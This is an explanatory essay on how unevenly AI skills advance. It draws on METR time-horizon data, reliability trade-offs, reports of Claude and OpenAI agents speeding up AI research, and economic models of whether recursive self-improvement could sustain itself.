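Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its Claude models did not turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics, which is weak evidence that capabilities advance one by one. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability governed everything, but their models might still be improving in other areas. The analyst suggests testing models on something that was not in their training, though outsiders don't know what the training included.

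Whether capabilities advance together or one by one matters most for the parts of AGI that have had little research. If capabilities advance together, these parts would improve anyway; otherwise, work on them would have to wait for attention and money, as research on the rarer cancers had to.

### Why correlated skills can arrive years apart

Even in a deep world, AI could reach human level at different times in different skills, because some tasks are harder than others. As a child grows, every shelf in a cupboard gets easier to reach, but the child still reaches the top one years after the bottom one. A high correlation between two skills means that models better at one tend to be better at the other, but it doesn't measure how far models are from human level at either.

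For its index, Epoch AI fits a separate curve for each benchmark, showing the score to expect from a model at each level of the index. A model that gains a few points on the index may go from a poor score to a near-perfect one on one test but improve little on a harder one.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares skills by a model's **time horizon**, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software. For software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these were doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at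 a similar rate. The horizon for self-driving doubled about every 20 months.

The table shows how long three skills would take to reach an eight-hour horizon, using round numbers close to these. The slow skill is invented. It starts at the same point as computer use and improves at the pace of self-driving.

| | Coding | Computer use | A slow skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 100 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
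| Doubling time | 4 months | 4 months | 20 months |
| Reaches 8 hours after | 9 months | 32 months | 13 years |

The three skills are perfectly correlated, since each new model is better than the last at all of them. Yet they reach the same standard 23 months apart in one case and more than twelve years apart in another. A study of test scores could correctly find a single common factor in these skills, but a forecaster could not use that finding to estimate the gaps.

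Correlation between capabilities makes some gaps easier to forecast. A time horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind, so if the horizons for coding and computer use both double every four months, computer use trails coding by about two years. METR's comparison found a lag of about that size. In 1971 nobody could have used the cure for Hodgkin lymphoma to work out how many years later a cure for pancreatic cancer would come.

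The estimate is only as reliable as the trends, and METR had few tests of skills with short horizons, so it could not tell whether such skills usually catch up. It also had no tests of management or nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Benchmarks are easier than real work in the same field because developers can run and score them cheaply and train on similar problems. METR concludes that the date of full automation will probably depend on the last skills to be automated, so identifying those skills is especially important.

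### How reliability moves the date

A model that succeeds only half the time would be of little use as an accountant. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, found that the tasks models complete 80 per cent of the time are roughly five times shorter than those they complete 50 per cent of the time. If horizons double every four months, a forecaster who requires 80 per cent reliability should expect a given horizon about nine months later than one who accepts 50 per cent.

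Models can meet higher standards of reliability only on much shorter tasks. On METR's typical curve, the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time a task doubles in length. If that held up to 99 per cent reliability, the horizon at 99 per cent would be about 200 times shorter than the horizon at 50 per cent, and models would reach a given horizon at 99 per cent two and a half years after reaching it at 50. A model with a 16-hour horizon at 50 per cent would have a horizon of about three hours at 80 per cent and less than five minutes at 99. The 99 per cent figure goes far beyond what METR measured, so it is only a rough guide. Reliability matters less when a person can easily check the answer and ask again.

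METR's paper found that models did much worse on "messier" tasks, which have less structure than a typical benchmark problem. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the people METR compares models with are more like new employees or remote contractors than people who know the job well. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced professional does in a day. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

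Scores from 2026 are still uneven between fields. Models have reached the ceiling on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, and on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research from its code and data. But according to R&D World, Anthropic reported in September that its new Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 per cent on a test of scientific research tasks, up from 24.7 per cent for its predecessor. This gap may not last long if scores can double from one model to the next.

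### AI that works on AI

AI could shorten these lags by speeding up AI research. If all AI research went twice as fast, a skill 32 months away would arrive in 16 months, and one 13 years away would arrive in six and a half years. But this would work only if slow research is what delays the skill.

The best public evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

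Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. In one exercise, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. In May 2025 the model sped up the code threefold on average, and in April 2026 a newer model sped it up about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

Claude is weaker at choosing goals. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a wrong choice, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. Picking only moments when the researcher was wrong made the comparison easier for Claude.

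In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully on its own in any area. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal work records such as Slack messages and acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's own work.

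At OpenAI, AI agents help much more with some research tasks than with others. According to the company's *Research acceleration*, its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

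Slow steps limit how much a company gains from fast ones, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, Anthropic's research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the rest, so the true gain could be larger. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the constraint.

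### Has the pace doubled?

Anthropic plans to have much stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). There was reason to want a second opinion, because METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May and found that the evidence, including a small staff survey, did not adequately support the company's conclusion about automated research.

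Anthropic then gave METR eleven weeks of access to internal data. In November, METR estimated that the pace of improvement in October was about twice that of a year before, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone had made progress about 1.8 times as fast, just short of Anthropic's threshold, but the range is wide enough that the true figure could be above or below it.

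Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) adds that Anthropic commissioned the report, that METR has close ties to the industry, and that Anthropic was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. These are good reasons for caution, but METR had criticised Anthropic's claims six months earlier, so it is not simply repeating what the company says.

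The blogger Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, thinks that a doubling in the overall pace of AI progress understates how much AI is speeding up research work. Progress also depends on chips and data, which AI assistance does not directly increase, and researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first. To double the overall pace, AI must have made research work much more than twice as fast. By the same reasoning, further doublings will probably be harder to achieve unless chips and data grow too.

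### Whether the feedback sustains itself

A faster pace does not by itself mean that progress will keep accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out when it would. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. In their model, better AI adds to research effort, more research effort leads to more efficient training methods, and more efficient methods lead to better AI. The loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

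- **The return to research.** Training methods have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort also roughly tripled, so this is about 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch index.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index, and it is the quantity nobody has measured well.

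If the third quantity is *x*, the condition is

1 × 6.5 × *x* > 1,

so *x* has to be more than about 0.15. One extra point, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent. In February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, when the index was 16 points higher, Anthropic's staff guessed that it made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At that rate, each point gained leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about 0.3 more, and so on until the effect dies away. In total, the feedback more than doubles the original gain.

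The staff's guess was probably too high, so the true figure is probably below 9 per cent. But the 9 per cent is an average over a period when the effect was growing. If research productivity had doubled over just the last four of those points, each would have raised it by 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

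METR's later finding of a doubled pace does not settle whether AI progress is feeding on itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which presents another model of the same loop, concludes that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and can start feeding on itself before anyone sees it accelerate. It adds that companies that learn from each other could sustain the loop together even if none could do so alone.

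### Acceleration in some skills only

Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research needs only the "narrow" abilities that improve training methods, such as writing efficient code. This may be their most important result for predicting when each part of AGI will arrive. Narrow abilities could accelerate while the "broad" abilities that most jobs require do not, in which case faster research would widen the gaps between skills.

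Narrow progress is most likely where a computer can check the result quickly, as in software, games and much of mathematics. Quick results from blood counts similarly helped doctors treat childhood leukaemia. If a model is learning to manage a team for a year, it may take a year to measure how well it did.

The acceleration could also stop early. Suppose training a model has two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training would then need 50.5% of the original computing power, and further improvements to that process could never bring it below 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts like this, each of which would end unless AI also learned to improve whatever had become the slowest part.

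They also describe how narrow progress might spread. A system that was only trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from a few examples while in use. That would help in almost every job, and might fix the weakness in storing memories for which GPT-5 scored zero. Such a discovery would affect the remaining parts of AGI in a way that no leukaemia drug affected other cancers. Nobody knows how likely it is. As of November 2026, people still set research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* by the British government's AI Security Institute.

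### Physical trials and adoption

Some work depends on physical tests that take time, however fast the research goes. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 chosen targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Scientists still had to test the designs in a laboratory, and a protein that attaches to its target is still far from being a drug that has passed human trials. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the list of AI discoveries confirmed by experiment "remains short".

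Most definitions of AGI leave out physical work, so slow clinical trials would delay a cure for cancer without delaying AGI. Trials would matter, and so would adoption, if AGI counted as achieved only once it had changed medicine or the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

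Slow adoption can also delay research, because AI companies need revenue and investment to pay for larger data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress still depends on more computing power, such cancellations could hold back every skill at once, including the ones AI is best at improving.
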